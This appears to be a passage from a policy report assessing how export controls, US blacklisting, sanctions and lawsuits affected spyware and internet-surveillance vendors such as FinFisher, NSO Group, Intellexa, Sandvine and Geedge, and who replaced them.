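The business shrank, and in 2019 a new owner turned it into Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky found Memento's newer spyware, Dante, while investigating attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's.

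It is hard to tell how much the licence contributed to the decline. The leak had already embarrassed customers and given antivirus companies the spyware's source code, which would have hurt sales under any licence. Some customers did find other suppliers. The leaked files listed Egypt as a customer. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, found both NSO's Pegasus and Predator, a product linked to Intellexa, on the phone of an exiled Egyptian politician. It attributed the Predator attack to the Egyptian government. This was displacement, though Egypt might have changed supplier after the leak anyway.

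### FinFisher's prosecution and insolvency

The German part of the Gamma business became FinFisher, a Munich company that continued to sell the spyware FinSpy. From the start of 2015, FinFisher needed a licence to export FinSpy outside the EU. The German government said it had not granted any, so officially these exports had stopped.

In 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake website aimed at supporters of a Turkish opposition protest march. Four organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the German news site netzpolitik.org, filed a criminal complaint in 2019. They argued that this version of FinSpy was newer than the licensing rule, so the company must have exported it without permission. Investigators searched 15 premises in Germany and Romania in October 2020.

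Prosecutors later moved to seize FinFisher's money. The company and two related firms became insolvent in early 2022 and stopped trading. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting surveillance software without a licence. The charges covered a deal worth about €5 million to supply Turkey's intelligence service. Prosecutors said the group had used a Bulgarian company to get around the German rules.

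Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows export law helping to put a supplier out of business. The insolvency came seven years after the licensing rule, and if the prosecutors are right, the company kept exporting for part of that time. The authorities also relied on outsiders to discover the spyware and work out its age. It would be harder to catch an exporter whose product left fewer traces on victims' devices, such as a system for analysing intercepted messages.

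FinFisher's customers probably lost the use of FinSpy gradually after updates stopped. Nobody has published a full account of what they bought instead, but several competitors were selling similar products in 2022. The end of FinFisher's sales may therefore only have interrupted its customers' surveillance.

The Helsinki Commission testimony had warned early about this group of companies, citing Gamma's conduct in Switzerland as a sign that vendors look for countries with convenient rules. The alleged use of a Bulgarian company shows that borders can complicate export controls even within the EU, where all members apply the same regulation but each runs its own licensing office.

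### Israel shortens its list

Israel's defence ministry licenses the country's spyware exports. In November 2021, shortly after the United States blacklisted NSO, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries eligible for cyber exports from 102 to 37. The remaining countries were mostly Western democracies, and those removed included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco, Mexico and two EU members, Hungary and Poland.

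The ministry did not publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether it barred all sales to the other countries or only made them harder to approve. In December it publicly tightened the declaration that foreign governments sign when they buy such tools. Buyers must promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and the declaration states that criticizing a government is neither.

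One of the companies affected was QuaDream, which sold spyware for iPhones and closed in April 2023. Israeli press reports linked its difficulties partly to the loss of export markets. But it closed days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware, and that exposure would have damaged it anyway.

Citizen Lab had traced QuaDream's systems to ten countries, including Hungary, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. None of these three was on the shorter list, so the reported cut did not immediately end use in the countries it left out. Either the sales were older than the list, which closed the market only to new customers, or the list had exceptions.

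Some of the business also moved abroad. Intellexa, founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, was already operating from Greece and other countries beyond the ministry's reach. Haaretz and TechCrunch later reported that Israeli specialists in finding software flaws had set up companies in Barcelona. The ministry can refuse a licence to an Israeli company far more easily than it can stop an engineer from taking a job in Spain. The shorter list was only one reason for these moves. Others included taxes and the cost of living.

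Israel's decision still had one advantage over the Wassenaar process, because a single ministry licensed several of the world's leading spyware vendors and could change the terms for all of them within weeks, without anyone else's consent. Governments that lost access to Israeli products probably had to pay more or accept less reliable spyware for a while, though nobody has measured how long.

### The Pall Mall Process

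Britain and France tried another approach in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London. Its founding declaration, included in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), recognises a need for "legitimate and responsible" development and use of commercial hacking tools. The process therefore aims to improve conduct in the market rather than abolish it. It covers spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in software flaws.

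A code of practice for states followed in April 2025. The Pall Mall Process describes it as "voluntary and non-binding". States that support the code commit to applying export controls to hacking tools and looking for gaps in the control lists. Twenty-seven states have endorsed it, including the United States, Germany and Italy. Israel, the United Arab Emirates and India have not, so a buyer refused by a state that supports the code can still turn to suppliers in countries that have not endorsed it.

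On 11 November 2026 the process produced its first guidelines for businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. The guidelines ask them to vet customers, build in safeguards and watch for abuse. Companies should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and should "consider" remedies for victims. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines. There are no penalties, and the governments that buy the tools and license their export are supposed to put pressure on companies.

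That could work for vendors who want British or American contracts, but it is unlikely to influence those whose customers are governments with no interest in the guidelines. Martin also reports complaints from some participants that the sponsors, Britain and France, want to limit other countries' access to such tools while promoting their own industries.

Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said campaigners had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable spyware after selling it, much as the developer of a closed AI model can cut off a customer. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre said the guidelines fell short and called for enforceable law. Two months earlier, Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware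 Abuse*, had also urged states to work towards a binding framework.

A binding agreement would probably have fewer members and, judging by Wassenaar, take years to negotiate. A voluntary code can move faster. This one went from a first conference to company guidelines in less than three years. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US research institute, thought the process had momentum but needed to show results soon. She told Starks that countries are taking steps at home, but that there is no clear way to track those steps and no mechanism for reporting back on them.

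## What happened to spyware makers after US blacklisting

The United States has gone further than the Pall Mall guidelines and punished spyware vendors by name. It first blacklisted two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, in November 2021. In July 2023 it added Cytrox, which created the Predator spyware, and Intellexa, which sells it. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Governments were still using Predator in late 2025, and someone was still using NSO's Pegasus in 2026, so the measures did not end the use of either product, though it is harder to say how much they reduced it.

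### The measures and how they work

| Date | Measure | Target | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Entity listing | NSO Group, Candiru | Cut the vendor off from American technology |
| March 2023 | Executive order on US government use | Vendors whose spyware threatens US security or enables abuse abroad | Take away a rich potential customer |
| July 2023 | Entity listing | Intellexa, Cytrox | Cut the vendor off from American technology |
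| February 2024 | Visa limits | People involved in the misuse of spyware | Make the work personally costly |
| March 2024 | Financial sanctions | Two people and five companies tied to Intellexa | Cut them off from American money and services |
| September 2024 | Financial sanctions | Five more people, and another company, tied to Intellexa | Cut them off from American money and services |

Blacklisting hurts a spyware vendor by restricting what suppliers can sell to it. US officials refuse licences for sales to NSO and Candiru by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Gizmodo noted that this can badly hamper a company that relies on American technology, as NSO does.

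The executive order doesn't ban all commercial spyware, so vendors that hope to sell to the US government have a reason to drop their worst clients. NSO could see the government as a possible customer, since US officials had reportedly spent several years considering whether to use Pegasus. In a report covered by The Record, Google similarly argued that limiting vendors' ability to operate in the United States helps change the incentives behind their growth.

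Financial sanctions are harsher. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, explained in March 2024 that they bar Americans and American companies from doing business with the people and companies on the list or giving them technical support. Foreign banks often refuse such customers too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars. The visa limits affect only people who want to visit the United States, but that may include engineers with other job offers.

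All of these measures are much less effective against a vendor that can replace its American suppliers, banks and customers.

### NSO was in trouble before the listing

In June 2021, five months before the listing, NSO had only $29 million in free cash, even after drawing all of a $30 million credit line. Globes reported that the company had $500 million of debt. The rating agency Moody's later cut NSO's rating by two levels, to eight below investment grade.

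In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that NSO's customers had used Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and activists. NSO's revenue fell in the quarter from July to September, according to financial documents described by BNN Bloomberg (2021). That quarter ended more than a month before the US blacklisted NSO.

NSO's position got worse after the listing. In December 2021 traders priced its debt at 60 to 70 cents on the dollar, which suggested they expected a default. The bank Jefferies told lenders it intended to stop administering the debt. But in November Israel had also reportedly shortened its list of approved markets, and Apple had sued NSO. The listing and these other events came so close together that NSO's accounts can't show how much damage each one did.

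Financial pressure on a vendor can also backfire, because a vendor that loses its respectable customers may depend more on the less respectable ones. *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO* (Cheslow, 2022) describes court papers showing that people within NSO Group disagreed about whether to keep selling to autocrats to stay in business.

Some of NSO's people left to start again elsewhere. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reported that Shalev Hulio, NSO's co-founder and former chief executive, moved into a group of cybersecurity ventures with old colleagues. A listing applies to a company, so its former staff can use their skills and contacts in a new one unless the government acts against them personally.

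### The WhatsApp lawsuit

Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, two years before the listing, over an attack on about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found this excessive and reduced it to about $4 million, but she also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

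NSO seemed to fear the injunction more than the fine. In November it asked the court to pause the injunction, calling the threat to the company "irreparable, potentially existential" (Starks 2025, *NSO Group claims WhatsApp case that holds company accountable for human rights*). NSO had a reason to exaggerate, but its argument is plausible, because spyware needs a way into the phone and WhatsApp, which billions of people have installed, is a very useful one.

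In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said it had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO, which used malicious links to target users (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). One of Meta's investigators said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing.

Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October because WhatsApp had not given "clear and convincing evidence" that NSO had violated the injunction. She did not find that NSO had obeyed it. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it identified the accounts, because NSO and other vendors could use them to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she called this a "calculated risk". Apple had dropped its own lawsuit in 2024 for a similar reason. A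 court order against a spyware vendor is therefore hard to enforce when the victim's best evidence would reveal how it detects spyware.

### American owners and the effort to leave the list

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that an American investment group had put tens of millions of dollars into the company and taken control. NSO had been worth about $1 billion in 2019. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a valuation depends on how it treats debt, but NSO's earlier backers probably lost most of their money.

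Investors had considered such a purchase years earlier. In December 2021 a source told BNN Bloomberg about talks to either shut Pegasus down or make it part of a larger business, in the hope that American ownership would improve its standing. NSO had also lobbied to get off the Entity List. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents Salvadoran journalists in a lawsuit against NSO, urged the Biden administration to keep refusing. It pointed out that NSO had argued in its defence that the listing made the United States an inconvenient place to hear the case.

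NSO apparently remains on the list. The Straits Times described it as blacklisted in June 2026, and no removal had come to light by early December. American suppliers therefore still need a licence to serve the company under its new owners. NSO evidently still hopes to win the US government as a customer. In its November 2025 filing, it complained that the WhatsApp injunction threatened its future work for the government.

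### Pegasus in Serbia

Serbia has had large student protests since November 2024. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, reported that 14 people, including a member of parliament, had been targeted with spyware. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that one of them, a student activist, had Pegasus on their phone. The attack took place between December 2025 and January 2026, more than four years after the listing and soon after the WhatsApp injunction. It was a zero-click attack, so the student did not have to open a link or do anything else.

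A second case followed in October. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students, had been a Pegasus victim that year. NSO says that its product is for fighting terrorism and crime and that the company stops any abuse it discovers.

Nobody has publicly identified the Pegasus customer. Amnesty International found signs that Serbian authorities had used a different program, NoviSpy, on two other phones, apparently installing it while they held the owners in detention. If the same authorities were behind the Pegasus attacks, they could still have used NoviSpy after losing Pegasus, but only on phones they could physically access. That would have made it much harder to spy on a rector who has not been arrested.

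Apple has since released updates that block the exploit used against the student. The updates protect every phone that installs them, whichever vendor or government is behind the attack, but only until someone finds another flaw.

How much NSO knows about such attacks is also disputed. On 3 December 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reported Tusk's claim that the company had access to data gathered with Pegasus in Poland. NSO has long denied any such role. If Tusk is right, NSO could monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed AI model can, and would have fewer excuses for missing abuse.

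### How researchers find Predator's customers

Intellexa publishes no customer list, so most of what outsiders know comes from its customers' servers. Recorded Future, an American security company, has tracked those servers since early 2024. Its *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) describes how the system is laid out.

The target receives a link to what may look like a local news site. The link leads to a server that Recorded Future calls Tier 1, which probably delivers the attack. This server passes its traffic to a rented server (Tier 2), which passes it to another (Tier 3) and then to an ordinary internet address in the customer's country (Tier 4). The intermediate servers are meant to hide the connection between the fake news site and the customer, such as a ministry in Luanda.

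Once researchers have found one Tier 1 server, they can look for others with a similar configuration, similar domain names or the same hosting companies. They then use records of internet traffic to follow the connections up the chain. Servers in Tiers 1, 2 and 3 communicated through port 10514, an unusual channel number that made the traffic easier to recognise. Every chain that Recorded Future analysed served a single customer, so a chain that ends in Angola suggests a customer in Angola.

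The purpose of a fifth tier is unclear, but Recorded Future connected it to FoxITech, a Czech company with earlier links to Intellexa. Customers' Tier 4 servers stay in contact with Tier 5, so researchers can sometimes tell that a customer is active even when they can't see its targets.

This method can show the address where a connection ends, but not which agency is using it. It also relies on traffic records that cover only part of the internet, and it gives little indication of how many phones a customer has infected.

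### Predator before and after the sanctions

The July 2023 listing did not stop Intellexa's deliveries. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) uses trade records to trace shipments by PULSE FZCO, a Dubai company that Recorded Future thinks was probably a front for Intellexa. In September and October 2023, PULSE sent goods to companies in the Philippines and Kazakhstan and to Botswana's intelligence service. The shipment to Kazakhstan was worth about $12.4 million. Predator activity in Botswana began about a month after the delivery there. The shipments did not necessarily break the American rules, since the goods may have contained nothing of American origin.

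Journalists and Amnesty International published a large investigation of Intellexa that October. The first financial sanctions followed in March 2024, within days of a Recorded Future report on Predator's servers. Recorded Future then saw a significant decline in Predator activity. In early September 2024, it reported finding new servers, including some that it linked to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Angola. The Treasury announced its second round of sanctions on September 16.

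| Suspected customer | What Recorded Future observed |
|---|---|
| Mozambique | Began in the first half of 2024 and was active until at least late June 2025 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Apparently stopped about two weeks after the September 2024 report |
| Angola | Went quiet at about the same time, resumed in early 2025 and was still active that December |
| Unnamed, possibly in Eastern Europe | Active only from August to November 2024 |
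| Egypt | Stopped contacting Tier 5 in March 2025 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Stopped contacting Tier 5 in May 2025 |
| Botswana | Stopped contacting Tier 5 in June 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia | Still in contact with Tier 5 in December 2025 |
| Iraq | Probably active in 2025 (medium confidence) |

Angola is the clearest case of delay. Its operator lost perhaps four to six months, unless it kept working through servers that nobody had found. Blacklisting failed most clearly in Mozambique, which apparently began using Predator after the entity listing and around the time of the first financial sanctions. The short-lived Eastern European system may have belonged to a customer that the September sanctions scared off, but Recorded Future thinks it could also have been a test.

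### Fewer servers, or better hidden ones

Recorded Future saw less Predator infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024 and thinks that activity has slowed. But Predator's operators had also spent two years learning from published reports how researchers were finding them, and had changed their habits accordingly:

- They used to choose domain names that imitated local news sites, which gave away the country. Many newer names are random pairs of English words.
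- They spread their servers over more hosting companies and varied the configurations, so one known server is less help in finding the next.
- They put up fake error pages, login forms and "under construction" notices to make the servers look harmless.
- They added a layer to the chain, which had only three in early 2024.
- They placed some servers behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites. An observer sees Cloudflare's address instead of the server's own.

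Detections can therefore fall even if use does not. If there were twelve customers in both 2024 and 2025, and researchers could find 80% of them in the first year but only 50% in the second, the number detected would fall from about ten to six. These percentages are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones.

Egypt shows how hard it is to tell whether a customer has stopped using Predator. Its system went silent in March 2025, which could mean that Egypt gave up Predator or moved to new servers. In December 2025 Google sent warnings to several hundred accounts that Predator customers had targeted, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). HEAL Security's summary of Google's findings lists Egypt among the countries with recent attacks. Some of those attacks may date from before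 March, but the warning makes it riskier to count Egypt as a customer that stopped.

### Google's count of zero-day attacks

Google's researchers track Intellexa differently, by analysing the attacks themselves. They look for zero-day exploits, which use previously unknown software flaws, and they attributed 15 of the roughly 70 they had discovered since 2021 to Intellexa. Hiding servers does less to conceal these attacks, because Google can find the exploit on a victim's phone or in a malicious link.

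The 70 are only some of the known zero-days. Google tracked 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The figure of 15 also covers the years before the sanctions, so it shows how capable Intellexa has been, but not whether that changed after 2023. To measure the effect of the sanctions, Google would have to publish Intellexa's number for each year and estimate how many attacks Google missed.

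The spyware market as a whole was not short of exploits. Decipher's *Google* (2026) reported that in 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-day attacks to spyware vendors than to government espionage groups. This comparison includes only the attacks Google could attribute, and one group may have become better at hiding. Still, an industry that lacked money or skilled staff would probably not have overtaken government groups.

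Exploits are expensive, partly because Apple and Google have made phones harder to attack. Vögele cites two brokers, one Russian and one in the United Arab Emirates, that were offering up to $20 million for the best exploits. Higher prices hurt every vendor, sanctioned or not, so American policy does not account for all of Intellexa's rising costs.

### Sanctions that did not last

On 30 December 2025, the Treasury removed Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou from its Intellexa sanctions list, according to The Hacker News (2025). This was less than four weeks after Google, Amnesty and Recorded Future published their findings. Hamou had been under sanctions for almost 22 months and the other two for about 15.

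The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* describes Hamou as a specialist in setting up offshore companies. ICIJ had found that she sat on the boards of more than 20 companies tied to Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. Her skills are therefore the kind a sanctioned vendor needs most, though that doesn't show she was still working for Intellexa.

The Treasury told Reuters that the removal was part of its normal administrative process. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026), senators objected that their staff had asked for a briefing on Intellexa and not received one. They counted seven people under sanctions before the removal, so four remained, including Dilian.

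Governments often lift sanctions to reward people who have changed their behaviour, since people who can never get off a list have no reason to change. But if the Treasury doesn't explain what the three did to earn their removal, others in the business can't learn what they need to change and may conclude that they only need to wait.

### What the Atlantic Council's maps count

Individual vendors can shrink while the market grows. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has tried to map the whole market. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) identified 435 entities in 42 countries. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the data from 2023 to 2024 and identified 561 entities in 46 countries.

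The researchers first identified vendors. They counted a company as a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil society groups had described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. They then searched company registers and other public sources for the vendors' owners, investors, suppliers and partners. An entity can be a person, so 561 is not the number of spyware companies.

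The total rose by 29%, mostly because the second edition added older entities that were missing from the first. Of the 130 entities added, only 43 were new in 2024. The other 87 included ten Mexican resellers that had been operating since at least 2011. The largest groups among the 130 were individuals (55) and investors (34), and only four were vendors.

Closures don't reduce the total either, because it includes every entity active at any time since 1992, even a vendor that sanctions had driven out of business. Measuring whether the market is growing requires the number active in each year. The researchers recorded an entity as active in 2024 even if they found no sign of activity that year, as long as they also found no sign that it had closed. This is reasonable for secretive companies, but it makes the data slow to show a decline.

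The maps are more useful for showing how vendors respond to pressure. Both editions found that vendors often change their names, move between countries and set up new companies with the same people. Graham and colleagues think these habits make the market more predictable, which should help governments that want to act against it.

### Resellers and investors

A foreign government may buy spyware without ever dealing directly with the vendor. In Mexico, intermediaries sold Pegasus to government buyers under contracts that appear to have disguised both the product and its maker. The Italian company RCS Lab, which later became known for a product of its own, resold Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan.

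Resellers weaken a listing in two ways. An American supplier that checks the Entity List may not recognise an unlisted reseller's name. A reseller can also offer a discredited vendor's product to officials who don't want the vendor's name on the contract. Graham and colleagues found only two resellers for their first edition and think many are still missing from the data. Most of the evidence came from leaks or governments that published their predecessors' files, so the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

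More US investors have also backed the spyware industry, even though US policy was trying to shrink it. The number of US investors in the data rose from 11 to 31, and all 20 new ones began investing in 2024. The first edition originally counted 12, but the researchers later removed the defence company L3Harris because it did not meet their definition of an investor. These figures don't measure how much money was invested.

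In late 2024 the American firm AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon, an Israeli spyware vendor that was not on the Entity List. The Italian government was later found to have used Paragon's spyware against activists. In early 2025 another American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which was on the list under its newer name, Saito Tech. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, but strictly it is a gap in the law, because an entity listing controls exports to a company, not investment in it. Financial sanctions like those on Intellexa would have blocked the Candiru deal.

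An American investor could in principle make a spyware vendor more careful, because the investor has more to lose in an American court. NSO's new owners are now a test of that idea. The attack on the Serbian student came too early to judge them by, since it probably began within three months of the purchase and the customer's contract may have been signed before it.

### Did the measures fail?

One reading of this record is that blacklisting failed. Someone hacked a Serbian student with Pegasus four years after the listing, Mozambique acquired Predator, and Candiru found an American investor. Some governments also had a history of buying from any willing vendor. Kazakhstan has used products from NSO, FinFisher and RCS Lab as well as Predator. A 2021 report, based on a 2018 Citizen Lab analysis, had already named Mozambique as a likely Pegasus user, so it had probably used spyware before it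 became Intellexa's customer. If Mozambique turned to Intellexa because it could no longer use NSO, it replaced one blacklisted vendor with another.

A customer that switches from Pegasus to Predator may lose the ability to infect phones remotely without a click. Pegasus can do this, but Recorded Future knows of no confirmed case in which Predator has. The customer may instead have to trick targets into opening a link, which cautious targets won't do.

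Another interpretation is that the measures made the business slower and more expensive. Vögele thinks sanctions have made it harder for Intellexa to get technology and technical support, and may push it to rely on personal devices and informal suppliers, which are easier to hack. The front companies and extra servers also cost money. The websites of four companies he links to Intellexa came online between 8 and 26 March 2024, starting three days after the first financial sanctions. The timing suggests a reaction to the sanctions, although one of the four, PULSE FZCO, had been shipping goods since at least September 2023.

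But publicity and lawsuits may have hurt spyware makers as much as US government action did. NSO's revenue was falling before it was blacklisted. QuaDream, which the United States never blacklisted, closed days after researchers exposed it, while NSO and Intellexa survived both exposure and blacklisting. Recorded Future thinks its own reporting is the likely reason some Predator customers stopped using the spyware, including the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

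Even that case is ambiguous, because the servers were shut down two weeks after Recorded Future's early September 2024 report but only a few days after the second round of sanctions. The customer may have been reacting to either one, or Intellexa may have shut the servers down because researchers had found them. The measures also depend on each other. Treasury officials learn about front companies partly from journalists, and a newspaper story about a vendor alarms a bank more when sanctions may follow.

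The evidence suggests that blacklisting made business somewhat harder for spyware makers but did not stop it. Intellexa went to great trouble to hide, which suggests the measures had some effect, but Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Mongolia remained connected to its servers. For most customers, it isn't possible to say whether surveillance stopped, paused or moved to another product.

No study has separated the effect of the American measures from that of exposure, lawsuits, Israel's shorter export list or better phone security. That would require monthly infection records for each vendor and a comparison group of similar vendors that had bad publicity but no sanctions. QuaDream fits that description, but one company is too few, and it had reportedly lost export markets too. Researchers would also need to track what buyers used afterwards. Nobody has reported what, if anything, the operator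 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used after its Predator servers became inactive.

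## Who replaced blacklisted makers of network-monitoring and camera systems

A government can replace its spyware without outsiders noticing, but replacing a system that monitors a whole country's internet traffic is harder to hide, because someone has to ship servers and install them at telephone exchanges and cable stations. Trade records and leaked company files show how Pakistan replaced Sandvine's system after the Canadian company left.

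### Sandvine's eight months on the Entity List

Sandvine made equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination. The equipment can keep video calls running smoothly for an internet provider or block a newspaper's website for a government. Citizen Lab's *Bad Traffic* (2018) matched devices on Turkish and Egyptian networks to Sandvine's PacketLogic product. In Egypt, someone was using the devices to redirect internet users to advertisements, probably to raise money covertly.

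The US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List on 27 February 2024. The department's only stated reason was that Egypt was using Sandvine's technology to block news and target political figures and human rights activists (Federal Register, 2024). As with NSO, officials would refuse licences for American supplies by default.

Sandvine soon struggled to win new clients and could not get crucial American components, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. New investors took over that summer. On 19 September the company announced that it had left 32 countries and would leave another 24. It would stop serving the Egyptian government in March 2025 and complete all other exits by the end of that year. It was leaving every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. In the same statement, now on the website of its successor, AppLogic Networks, it admitted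 that governments had misused its products and that its response had been insufficient.

The US Commerce Department took Sandvine off its Entity List on 21 October 2024, just under eight months after adding it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), a senior official called this a "clear example" of how a listing can shape a company's behaviour.

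The change was expensive for Sandvine, because the 56 countries had provided about 45% of its 2023 revenue, according to court documents described in CTV News' *Waterloo, Ont. tech company Sandvine granted court order to explore refinancing, sale*. In November 2024 the company sought protection from its creditors, to whom it owed $431.8 million, and expected its revenue to be half that of 2023 (McIntyre 2024, *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue*). Companies don't usually give up that much business voluntarily, so Sandvine's case is better evidence that a listing changed a vendor's conduct than anything NSO or Intellexa did.

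Sandvine also had unusually good reasons to comply. It needed American parts, and more than half its revenue came from countries where it could keep selling. A spyware vendor that sells mainly to governments the US objects to would have to give up nearly all its customers to get off the blacklist, and might prefer to find other suppliers.

### Checking the exit from Egypt

Egypt was the only country Sandvine named among the 56 it said it would leave, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following US sanctions* (2024), so outsiders can't easily check the other exits. The exit from Egypt is disputed. In February 2026 eleven rights groups and news outlets wrote to AppLogic that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. In their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), they asked for proof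 of the withdrawal and an account of any equipment left behind.

AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business or owns hardware in Egypt. But Egyptian telecoms companies may own Sandvine equipment and still be running it. AppLogic also said that customers need a licence to use its blocking features. This could let it disable old machines, but it didn't say whether the Egyptian licences have expired.

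The continued blocking is weak evidence against Sandvine. The letter's main example, the news site Zawia3, was already inaccessible in February 2025, a month before service to the government was due to end. Egypt could also be using another company's equipment, or a simpler method that doesn't require deep packet inspection, such as having internet providers refuse to look up a website's address. Censorship continued in Egypt, the country that had led to Sandvine's listing, after the company left.

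### Geedge takes over in Pakistan

Sandvine had an $18.5 million contract, dated December 2018, for Pakistan's Web Monitoring System, according to an investigation by Coda magazine quoted in Naya Daur's *Who Are the Companies Working With Pakistani Authorities on Web Monitoring* (2019). The system was to inspect traffic and record data about it for the national telecoms regulator.

Geedge Networks, a Beijing company, supplied the replacement. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded it in 2018. InterSecLab, a research group, analysed more than 100,000 leaked Geedge documents for its report *The Internet Coup* and found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unidentified country. Amnesty International studied the same leak alongside trade records.

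Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny, and Geedge quickly took its place (The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025)). Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) describes a status document dated 8 December 2023, 81 days before the United States blacklisted Sandvine. The document shows Geedge's system at four sites, including two telephone exchanges and a station where undersea cables come ashore. The system already held 650,000 web addresses.

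The listing therefore didn't cause this replacement. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes Sandvine's exit to the pressure of US sanctions, but Sandvine left before the listing, so this can be true only if the company was trying to avoid a listing it saw coming. Sandvine said it had left 32 countries by September 2024, and Insolvency Insider's *Sandvine Corporation et al., CCAA* describes those exits as a response to the listing. If Pakistan is one of the 32, which seems likely, at least one exit came before the listing.

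Pakistan got its new system from Geedge within a year, and the first version ran partly on repurposed Sandvine equipment. Geedge also reused devices, made by the American company Niagara Networks, that copy traffic from fibre-optic cables. A Pakistani company that had received Sandvine's shipments helped to install and maintain the new system. AppLogic told The Globe and Mail that it had not been aware of Geedge, and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no special Sandvine capability. That is plausible, but off-the-shelf equipment left behind by one supplier can still be useful to the next.

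The people of Pakistan may be worse off with the new supplier. Amnesty found that Geedge's system can block VPNs, show which phone and SIM card visited a website, and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. In the formula for harm averted, s may have been above 1. How much of any added harm is due to Sandvine's withdrawal depends on whether Pakistan would have upgraded anyway. It had a reason to upgrade, because it had wanted the original system to search the web for forbidden keywords, which the technology of the time did not do well.

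The withdrawal also did not affect Pakistan's other main surveillance system, which can intercept the calls and messages of more than four million people at once. That system uses technology from the German company Utimaco, sold through Datafusion in the United Arab Emirates.

### Geedge's other customers

Pakistan is the only country where the published findings show Geedge replacing Sandvine. Geedge began working for Kazakhstan around 2019, Ethiopia around 2021 and Myanmar in 2023. According to The Globe and Mail, Geedge gave all three governments capabilities they had not had before. Most of its known foreign business therefore expanded surveillance rather than replacing Sandvine's systems, and would probably have happened even if Sandvine had stayed in every market it served.

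The leak can't show who replaced Sandvine in the countries it left later, because the documents leaked in 2024 and Sandvine had until the end of 2025 to leave the last 24 countries. Some of those customers may have turned to Geedge, bought from a different company, or kept their old machines running without support. The best example of a listing changing a vendor's behavior therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the listing reduced surveillance.

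Geedge's customers depend on the company more than the user of a downloaded AI model depends on its developer. Geedge's staff manage systems remotely from China, Global Voices reports, and customers receive new features through software updates, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. Without updates, a firewall would gradually get worse at recognising new VPNs. But only Geedge, a Chinese company, or the Chinese government could cut off the updates, and neither has shown any wish to do so.

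Western governments may have limited leverage over Geedge through its suppliers. Amnesty says Geedge's software won't run without a licensing component from the French company Thales, which Thales disputes. The component only checks whether a customer has paid, so even if Amnesty is right, Geedge's engineers could probably write a replacement.

### Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime after 2019

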